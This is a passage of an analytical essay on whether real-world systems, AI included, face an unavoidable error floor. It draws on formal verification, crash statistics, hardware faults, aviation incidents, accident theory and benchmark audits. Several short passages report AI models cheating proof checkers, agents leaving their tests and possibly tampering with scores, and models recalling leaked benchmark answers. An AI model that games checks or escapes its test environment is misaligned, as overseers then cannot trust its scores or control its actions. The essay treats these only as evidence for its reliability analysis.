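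The remaining boundary can also be small enough to test thoroughly. The specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools that contained the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, whereas each whole system had at least 20,000. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Sometimes formal proof only changes which software people have to trust. Amazon uses verified code, written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, to add random noise to statistics and so protect the privacy of the people in the data. The developers of Lean (2026) note that the code in use doesn't go through Lean's compiler. People therefore have to trust the custom tool that extracts the code instead of the compiler.

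A specification can also leave out something the system's users want. IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug. No proof could settle that disagreement, because it is about what the system should do.

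### When AI writes the proof

Writing proofs used to take so much skilled labour that few projects attempted it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of tasks in the verification system Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. On a related test in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, so current models probably do better than these 2025 figures.

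As with the subset sum checker, failed attempts only lower coverage (here to 27% in Lean), as long as the checker and specification are sound. But Bursuc and colleagues found a few specifications that a trivial program could satisfy, and they had to screen the models' answers for ways of cheating the checker.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show that a verifier can accept a program without checking that its result is correct. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating verified code. On one set of simple programming tasks, the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no formal statement of what their result should be. Dafny had checked other properties, such as whether the programs would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a definition in a separate specification, though this is a rough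 test, since a program can also state a meaningful requirement directly in its code.

Their own method requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but about 11% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests. One possible reason is a weak specification. For example, the specification for a program that should find the largest number in a list might require only that the result be at least zero. The program could then return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass verification.

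In a larger project, AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a common program for compressing files, and proved properties of it. One theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. A program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but the project proved other properties too.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes an attack on the program by another AI agent. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the unverified software that every Lean program relies on. It also crashed the part that opens archives, which had no proofs, with a 156-byte file labeled as containing an enormous amount of data.

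The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026, the developers of Lean fixed a bug in its kernel, the part that checks proofs, that could let a malicious program pass off a false theorem as proved. Its discoverer used an AI model to find it. Six days later, the developers fixed another. According to Lean's release notes, an independent checker called nanoda didn't share this second bug but had a different one, and the researcher Ramana Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both bugs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, which let Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem.

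Developers fixed all three bugs, and none of them followed from the fact that a consistent system can't prove its own soundness. But the case of the two checkers shows a limit of redundancy. If their bugs are different, an accidental mistake will rarely get past both, but an adversary can look for an invalid proof that does. An AI model trained to get its proofs accepted may do the same.

### Proofs about machines in the physical world

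Proofs can improve software that controls machines. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that AI agents produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing codebases and found bugs in a drone autopilot. Proving that a drone won't hit anyone would also require a description of wind, motors and people.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed proofs of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

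Suppose, for example, that the delivery robot brakes as soon as it detects a person, and the specification is that it must be stationary before anyone can touch it. The world model assumes that the camera detects everyone before they come within 3 metres, that the robot reacts and brakes at least as well as in the kerb example, and that no one moves faster than a set speed.

From 1.5 metres per second, the robot stops in 1.2 seconds, and someone walking towards it at the same speed covers 1.8 metres in that time. Adding the robot's own stopping distance of 1.05 metres gives 2.85 metres, so it stops just before they meet. The same calculation gives a top speed for the robot if people may move faster:

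| Fastest approach the model allows | Highest robot speed at which the proof works |
|---|---|
| Walking, 1.5 m/s | 1.57 m/s |
| Jogging, 3 m/s | 0.95 m/s |
| Cycling, 8 m/s | 0.25 m/s |

The proof doesn't depend on predicting where anyone will go. The engineers also don't need to understand the neural network that chooses the route, as long as a simple braking routine can always override the network. But the proof no longer applies if someone steps out of a doorway one metre away, or if ice makes the brakes less effective. Engineers could add doorways and ice to the model, but the robot would have to go even more slowly, and might be too slow to deliver anything.

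Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world are unattainable. He thinks researchers will, at best, prove things about rough approximations of the world over short periods. The two studies of verified software support part of his argument, since the proofs made wrong assumptions about how a network or a processor behaves, even though engineers had designed and documented that behaviour.

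Such proofs are still useful because they turn a vague worry about the robot into a list of assumptions that engineers can check. Engineers can test the brakes on ice, and the robot can slow down when its wheels begin to slip. If the assumptions hold on all but one trip in a million, the chance of a forbidden collision is at most one in a million per trip. Engineers have to estimate how often the assumptions fail from observation, which is hard for rare events or for streets that the robots themselves are changing.

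The proposal is most doubtful where nobody can write an adequate model or specification. Engineers can express stopping distances in a few equations, but proving that a new DNA sequence could never make anyone ill would require a far better model of the human body than any that exists. Specifying which effects a persuasive chatbot may have on its users would be even harder. A system could refuse every case it can't prove safe, but in fields like these it might have to refuse nearly everything.

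## Failure records of systems in use

Driverless cars, like the delivery robot, have to predict what pedestrians and other drivers will do. Regulators count the cars' crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the longest record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

### Which crashes driverless cars still have

Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers (95% fewer). About 183 of its crashes injured someone, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers (82% fewer). These totals include crashes that other people caused. Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, but the method has passed peer review, the crash reports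 are mandatory, and anyone can download the data.

Some kinds of crash have almost disappeared, and others haven't:

| Crashes with a reported injury | Human benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles collide at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Car hits a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 72 | 2 |
| Car hits a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
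| Secondary crash, following an earlier one | 55 | 23 |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, but only about a sixth of human drivers'. The car in front can do little to prevent one except avoid braking unexpectedly. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, because that is a legal question, so nobody can tell from these figures how many of the 183 crashes its cars could have prevented.

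Single-vehicle crashes give indirect evidence of fault, because no other driver can be to blame. Waymo had no such crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 54. Liability insurance claims also give a rough measure of responsibility. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to a study described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

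Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. If the simulation is right, a good driver can't always escape someone else's mistake. The exercise can't detect new kinds of crash that the software might cause, because it starts from crashes that humans had.

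### Has the crash rate reached a floor?

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises work by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, who found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. Waymo reported 82% fewer at about 170 million miles, and the figure is still 82% at 271 million. These are running totals, so earlier miles could hide a recent improvement, but the reduction over the last 100 million miles also works out at about 82%.

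A steady figure like this depends as much on human drivers as on Waymo's cars, although we would also expect it if Waymo had reached an error floor. Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco, but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates are fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, so most of the difference comes from the human rates of 6.71 and 2.49.

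If many of the remaining crashes are other drivers' fault, the crash rate could also fall without any change to Waymo's software, for example if more of the cars behind Waymo's braked automatically. A lasting plateau in the rate would then reflect human drivers' mistakes and wouldn't show that the software had reached its limit.

The figure for serious injuries did improve, from 92% to 95%, but both percentages are based on only about three crashes in total. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. It doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough to give a statistically clear result.

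The record also leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. In unusual situations the cars can request information from a person at a remote centre, which is a mild form of abstention. The 82% figure therefore applies to cars with remote help, on the streets where Waymo has chosen to operate.

### Chips that calculate wrongly

A processor can return a wrong result without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, tested more than a million processors at the Chinese company Alibaba and found the fault in about 3.6 in every 10,000.

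Silent data corruption matters for AI because thousands of processors train a large model together. Each calculates part of an update, and the system combines the parts and applies the result to every copy of the model, so a wrong number from one chip can spread to all of them. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces most such errors to hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough wear. In its experiments, the model's parameters drifted away from their correct values while its training error stayed about the same, so engineers who watched only the training error would not have noticed the drift.

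Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of a training run on about 16,000 graphics processors. Engineers attributed six of them to silent data corruption, or about one for every 400 years of processor time. That count includes only the cases they noticed, so the true number could be much higher.

Engineers can limit the damage from chip faults without making perfect chips. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied how such faults affect models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults caused sudden jumps in the training error, and others changed the parameters permanently. Their program repeats the latest training step when it detects a suspicious update, which removed most of the harm. The repeated step could go wrong again on the same defective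 chip, so engineers still need to find and replace the chip.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, looked for the calculations that most need protection. Faults did the most damage in the part of the model that determines how strongly each word bears on the others. By repeating those calculations and monitoring others, they kept training close to normal even when they injected many faults, though training became 1.65% to 6.76% slower. Both teams worked with small models, so it is less certain how well these methods would work on the largest ones and how much they would slow training.

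### A bit flip and six thousand aircraft

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in clear, smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the American investigators' preliminary report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds. BEA, the French accident investigation agency, thinks the plane probably pitched down while one flight-control computer was taking over from another.

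Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), Airbus told airlines that one type of flight-control computer was vulnerable when it ran software version L104, but not when it ran earlier versions. In the worst case, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

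SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre, considers a cosmic ray a more likely cause than the Sun, because no solar particle storm was in progress that day. It also says Airbus reached its diagnosis by testing several possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruling out everything except a bit flip.

About 6,000 aircraft needed the remedy. For most, this meant returning to the previous version, L103+, which took around three hours per aircraft. Within three days, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting.

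Going back to older software removed a program that apparently let a flipped bit move the tail, though particles could still flip bits. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how software can guard against flipped bits. On an earlier Airbus landing-gear system, Daniels and his colleagues stored three copies of every critical number, so that the computer could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. He suspects that L104 added a function without enough such protection and without a cross-check by another computer, but he presents this as a guess.

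If the diagnosis is right, Airbus removed this failure mode from its fleet, though the physical event that triggers it is as common as before. The evidence for the diagnosis is still incomplete, and in July 2026 EASA, the European aviation regulator, called the computer's malfunction only a possible contributing factor. One incident is also too few to compare the two versions' failure rates, so the case for L103+ depends on the engineers' account of the cause and on its longer history in service.

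AeroMorning reports that Airbus had designed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight, so fixing the fault by going back to L103+ presumably gave up some of that protection. EASA now also allows later computers that don't have the fault.

Airbus had dealt with a similar accident in 2008, when a Qantas A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators considered a bit flip extremely unlikely. A faulty sensor unit had sent false spikes of data, and when two spikes came about 1.2 seconds apart, the software responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down. Airbus redesigned that software. Seventeen years later, a different model pitched down, apparently for a different reason, so fixing the first fault couldn't have prevented the second.

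Being part of the world probably did cause the A320 incident, because a cosmic ray can strike only a computer that exists in the physical world. Engineers found a way to stop this kind of failure from moving the aircraft.

### Agents and the tests they take

In 2026, AI agents acted on computer systems outside their tests (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR, 2026; OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

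This bears on embeddedness because the agent, the test and the scoring program all run on machines in the same world. The agent may be able to reach the computer that stores its score, but tests are normally designed as if it could affect the outcome only through its answers, just as Alexei acts only through his controller. A high score could therefore mean that the agent solved the problems or that it interfered with the scoring.

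But each incident required a security hole that let the agent out of its test and an agent disposed to use it. Developers can close the holes and train the agent differently. A computer outside the universe could have done the same thing if it had the same network connection. A few incidents can't establish whether agents will keep finding new holes as fast as developers close the old ones, especially without a count of the test runs in which nothing happened.

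### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will have accidents however well people design and run them. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators wrongly concluded that the reactor held too much water and reduced the emergency supply. Part of the core melted.

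Perrow thought two properties made such accidents unavoidable. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and no easy way to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a muddle in one department can wait until Monday. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. His argument has four steps:

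1. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody has foreseen.
2. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before the operators understand it.
3. Safety devices add more parts, and therefore more possible combinations.
4. Complexity calls for operators who are free to improvise, but tight coupling calls for strict central control, and an organisation can't fully have both.

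Perrow called the accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, and he accepted that they might be very rare. His claim is therefore about the chance that a system ever fails, and it doesn't imply an error floor. He concluded that giving up some systems, including nuclear power, was the only adequate answer.

The A320 case fits the third step well, since a change meant to make the aircraft safer seems to have created a new way for it to fail. It fits the second step less well, because the autopilot recovered within seconds and airlines had time to change the software before anyone died.

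Perrow's argument also doesn't show that unforeseen combinations will never run out, or that engineers can't find them faster than they cause accidents. A complex system could have a good chance of never failing if its risk fell fast enough, and Perrow gave no reason why that can't happen.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier, aircraft land in quick succession on a short moving deck, close to fuel and weapons, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and close attention to small mistakes. They also had an answer to the fourth step. A carrier normally runs by rank, but even a very junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing, so the same organisation can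 switch between centralised and decentralised control.

Their choice of cases weakens this evidence. They picked organisations with good records and then looked for what these had in common. To show that the practices prevent accidents, they would also have needed to look for organisations that followed the same practices and had accidents anyway.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He considered this a hard test for Perrow's theory because there had never been an accidental nuclear war, so he searched the archives for near misses.

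One failure happened during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. A guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

In another case, the air force kept a bomber circling near its radar station at Thule, in Greenland, as a safety measure, so that the crew could check whether the station was still there if contact was lost. In 1968, the bomber crashed nearby with nuclear weapons on board. If they had exploded, they could have destroyed both the station and the bomber meant to check on it, which would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

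Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. He also found that organisations often learned little from close calls, because people had reasons to hide them or describe them as successes. La Porte objected that his group had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident.

Sagan's evidence is strong against the idea that redundancy and discipline are enough, but near misses don't clearly show whether disaster is unavoidable. The fighters in Wisconsin nearly took off, which supports Perrow, but somebody stopped them, which the Berkeley researchers could count as a safeguard that worked. Decades without an accidental war also fit both views, since both allow accidents to be extremely rare.

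### What accident records can decide

Accident counts work best for comparing systems used in similar conditions, and conditions change. Waymo has 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles. If it moved half of its Phoenix driving to Los Angeles, its average rate would rise even if every car drove as well as before. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust it for the time of day.

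Under-reporting distorts comparisons as well. Waymo's cars record even minor contact, whereas people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects the human figure for this, but without the correction the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The problem is worse for records of silent data corruption, because nobody can estimate the missing cases by asking the people involved. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log AI agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases.

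Repairs make it harder to estimate future risk from the number of past accidents. Suppose two fleets have each had ten accidents. One fault caused all ten in the first fleet, while ten different faults caused one each in the second. Engineers have since fixed all these faults. The first fleet is probably much safer now, but the risk of another accident in the second may have barely fallen, because each of its accidents came from a fault that nobody had seen before.

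This comparison no longer works when engineers fix every fault after its first accident, because no fault appears twice. They can still look at the gaps between accidents. If new faults appear after 1, 3, 9 and 27 million miles, there may be few left. If they appear every 3 million miles, either the engineers are finding faults no faster than they introduce them, or a very large number remain. Neither pattern proves what will happen next, because the next software update can add faults, as L104 seems to have done.

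Accident records can show that a failure mode is removable if the failure stops and engineers understand why. They can't measure an error floor, because the floor would also have to hold for versions of the system that nobody has built.

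## Evidence that would tell the positions apart

Since accident records can't measure an error floor, the dispute needs evidence on which the two sides would disagree in advance. The claims imply different results for four measurements:

| Measurement | If being part of the world guarantees failure | If any failure can be removed or made rare enough |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate as capability grows | Levels off above zero under every design | Keeps falling, or levels off only until engineers change the design |
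| Error when the environment contains the agent | Higher than on the same task seen from outside, by a gap that stops shrinking | The gap shrinks as agents improve, unless the world is built to contradict them |
| Repaired failure modes | Come back in other forms | Stay away while the repair is in place |
| New failure modes | Keep appearing at a steady rate | Appear less and less often if the environment stays the same |

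People who think residual error can be harmless could accept either column. They predict that injuries and losses will fall even if the error rate doesn't, so researchers would need to count errors and harm separately to test this view.

The third row depends on how broadly engineers define a failure mode. Suppose they stop the robot from driving into glass doors, and it then drives into a glass bus shelter. This collision is a new failure mode if the old one was defined as "hits glass doors", but a recurrence if it was defined as "hits glass". Investigators would have to write down the definition before the repair, or either side could cite the collision as support.

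### Why a floor is hard to see

Suppose engineers train one type of model with larger and larger computing budgets and measure its error each time. Here are two formulas for the error at a budget of *C* units, the first without a floor and the second with a floor of 0.5%:

> error = 10% × *C*^−0.3
>
> error = 0.5% + 9.5% × *C*^−0.35

| Computing budget | Error without a floor | Error with a floor |
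|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16% | 0.58% |

Up to 1,000 units, the two error rates never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points. A test with 1,000 questions is too small to distinguish them, because at an error rate of 2.5% its result is uncertain by about one point either way. At a million units, a test with 10,000 questions would be enough, with about 16 errors in one case and 58 in the other. But reaching a million units would take a thousand times the engineers' largest budget so far.

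An error rate of 0.16% would rule out a floor of 0.5%, but not a floor of 0.1%. If the error instead levelled off just above 0.5%, this would show only that one type of model had stopped improving, as a trigram model does. Measurements can therefore refute a floor at a stated error rate, but they can't refute one at an unstated rate or prove that every possible design has a floor. The claim that a floor exists would be much easier to test if its proponents said what the rate was.

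Improvement can also slow down when engineers can remove every fault. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe a program with a finite number of faults, which engineers repair as each one causes a failure. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later repairs make less difference. In one set of data, from tests of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected running time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

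A graph of this program's failure rate would flatten as if it were approaching a floor. But if every repair works, each fault causes at most one failure, so the number of faults is a mistake bound, a limit on the total number of failures. Real repairs sometimes add new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a program.

Extending a fitted curve far beyond the data is risky in either direction. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, report that removing six bugs from a program cut its failure rate per input from 98% to 0.08%. A straight line through the logarithms of these rates implies that removing 23 bugs would make the program reliable enough to control an aircraft. But the line assumes that each repair cuts the failure rate to about a quarter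 of its previous value, while the last three repairs together cut it only to about 29%. Butler and Finelli used the line to show that testing would take too long even if the line were right, since finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

### Floors that come from faulty tests

If the answer key is wrong for one question in 200, a perfect system will have a measured error of 0.5%, which is enough to make the first curve look like the second.

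SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests for the solutions. Three experts reviewed each problem before it was included. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each one. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

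About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, were faulty, and the best model was failing 19%, so the faults could account for most of the remaining error. In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests checked fixes for three.

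Leaked answers distort scores in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, so each had probably seen them in training. A measured error rate could therefore be too high because of faulty tests, too low because of leaks, or about right because the two cancel out.

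OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark and found serious faults in about 30% of the 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians, had similar trouble. Its first public example contained a nonsensical formula, as the problem's author confirmed in a reply to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

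Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all the models' scores rose after the corrections, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. This makes sense, because a wrong answer key lowers the score of every good model about equally. A benchmark with such errors can therefore be good enough to compare models and still be useless for finding the lowest error rate they can reach.

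Auditors also need to check the questions that models get right. OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct solutions. It was much less likely to find tests that accept wrong solutions, which make the measured error too low.

### The constant in scaling laws

Another apparent floor comes from how developers measure language models during training. A model's loss on each word of a text is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. The average loss falls roughly as a power of the model's size, as Hägele and colleagues note. Some versions of this scaling law add a constant, which remains no matter how large the model is or how much data it learns from.

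The constant measures how unpredictable the text is. Suppose a collection of documents contains many sentences in which someone picks a number from one to eight at random. The best possible model gives each number a probability of one eighth, so its loss is three bits every time, and no training can reduce that. But if a user asks the same model to pick a number from one to eight, every number in that range is a good answer, so its error rate on this request is zero.

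A model can also reach the lowest possible loss and still make false statements, because a model that imitates its training data perfectly will repeat the myths in it. The constant therefore isn't a lower limit on the rate of failure, and a model that reaches it may fail more or less often than the size of the constant suggests. Like other kinds of noise, the constant is also unrelated to embeddedness.

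### How many clean trials are enough?

A failure that happens once in a million trials will rarely appear in a test with a few thousand questions. If a system fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A team that sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show at that confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the team needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million trials in total if one failure occurs.

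The forty delivery robots together make about 1.15 million decisions a day, so they could complete three million in less than three days. A bound on their lifetime failure probability is much harder to demonstrate. To keep the chance of an accident in ten years below 1%, the fleet must average less than one accident per 420 billion decisions. Demonstrating this by trials alone would take about 3,000 years of operation without an accident.

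Littlewood and Strigini suggest a Bayesian calculation, which gives a probability for what will happen next. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for time *t* without failing has this chance of running for a further time *s*:

> *t* / (*t* + *s*)

A year without failure therefore gives a 50% chance of a second year without failure. For a 99% chance of ten years without an accident, the fleet would first have to run for 990 years without one. This is a third of the other figure, but neither test is possible.

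Requirements for aircraft are stricter still. Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy that just met this requirement would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Such requirements are reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure of a critical system in 30 years, even if that system fails on average only once in a billion hours.

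Testing is practical for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even this aircraft standard takes only 16 days. This might work for an AI model that answers occasional, self-contained questions, but not for the delivery robot, because it decides every second and each decision changes the situation it faces next.

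Testing the parts of a redundant system separately saves time, but it doesn't show whether they fail independently. Suppose three versions of a program vote, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about once in three billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, there is still about a 92% chance that a hundred-year test would include no joint failure, which would lead the engineers to conclude wrongly that the versions were independent.

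Programs written by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the versions have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. For example, suppose every version handles half of the inputs perfectly and fails on 2% of the other half. Each version then fails on 1% of all inputs, but two versions fail together on 0.02%, twice the 0.01% that independence would predict.

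Experiments like this can show that failures aren't independent, but Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can run them for long enough to show that the failures of an extremely reliable system are independent. A good record with earlier products doesn't add much evidence either. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a company's first ten systems built with a method all succeeded, an observer who started with no opinion of the method should give the eleventh a 92% chance of success.

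These figures hold only if the tests resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure a program's reliability in one environment and calculate it for another. This is a particular problem for embedded agents, because they are part of the conditions they work in. For example, if a single robot makes three million decisions without an error, that is weak evidence of how reliable robots would be on a street with forty of them.

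None of this rules out very reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini report that telephone switches in the United States met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew how reliable the switches were only because so many had been in use for so long. If a system's failure rate is too low to demonstrate, being unable to demonstrate it isn't evidence that failure rates have a minimum they can't go below.

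### An experiment that varies only embeddedness

To find out whether being part of the world causes errors, researchers could give an agent the same task with different degrees of embeddedness. Suppose the agent runs one of forty robots in a simulated town, and every minute it forecasts whether an alley will be busy in ten minutes' time. The researchers change three things:

| What changes | Less embedded | More embedded |
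|---|---|---|
| Whether outputs alter outcomes | The crowd reacts to another program's forecasts | The crowd reacts to the agent's forecasts |
| Whether the town contains copies of the agent | The other 39 robots run a different program | The other 39 robots run the agent's program |
| How large the agent is relative to the town | It can store everything that could affect the alley within ten minutes | It can store only a small part of this |

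The crowd has to react to forecasts in both versions. If it did so only in the version where the forecasts are the agent's, that town would be more complicated as well as more embedded, and the added complexity might explain any extra errors. To keep the versions comparable in other ways, the program that replaces the agent should forecast about as accurately as the agent does, and the 39 other robots should use the alley about as often whichever program they run.

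Relative size is harder to define, but Lewandowski and colleagues offer a starting point. In Conway's Game of Life, a cell's colour one step ahead depends on a block of nine cells, two steps ahead on a block of 25, and 100 steps ahead on a block of 40,401. The researchers could work out how much of the town can affect the alley within ten minutes, then give the agent enough memory for all of that area, a tenth of it or a hundredth of it.

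An agent with less memory will probably make more errors in every version of the town. The interesting result would be a larger increase in errors when the town reacts to the agent or contains copies of it. An ordinary simulation runs the agent on a separate computer and pauses until the agent answers. The test would be more realistic if the town kept changing while the agent computed.

The crowd must react in a way that still makes a correct forecast possible. If it always did the opposite of what the agent predicted, the experiment would only repeat the lamp argument. Even with milder reactions, the lowest possible error may differ between versions. In a small simulated town, the researchers could calculate this minimum for each version and count only the error above it.

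They would then repeat the experiment with increasingly capable agents. If embeddedness guarantees extra error, the more embedded agents should keep making more errors however capable they become; otherwise, the gap should shrink towards zero. Comparing two versions of the same task also avoids some problems with benchmarks, since a scoring fault affects both versions about equally. If both error rates are around 2%, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes about 160,000 independent forecasts per version, which is feasible in a simulation.

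The pattern of errors would also help engineers decide what to fix. If extra errors appeared only when the other robots were copies, the robots could randomise their routes or run different programs. If the extra errors appeared only when the robots had little memory, adding more might be enough.

If the disadvantage disappeared, that would refute the claim that being part of the world always causes extra error, at least for the parts of embeddedness the town includes. A persistent disadvantage would be weaker evidence, because a better design might still remove it. The experiment also leaves out hardware faults, since nothing in the simulated town can damage the computer that runs the agent.

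### Theorems that would count

A theorem can cover every possible system, which an experiment can't. The diagonal arguments prove that for every system there is some world in which it fails. A proof of an error floor would have to show that there is one world like ours in which every feasible system errs at or above some fixed rate. The inputs would have to come from a natural distribution, such as the questions people ask, and not from an adversary who chooses them after seeing the system.

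Kalai and Vempala's result about lunches comes closer to this than the diagonal arguments do, but it applies only to calibrated models, and its bound can shrink as the training data grow. Cryptography also comes close. If its standard assumptions are correct, no program can guess the bits of a well-encrypted random message much better than chance in a feasible amount of time. A system that has to guess will get about half the bits wrong, even though nobody designed the message to defeat it.

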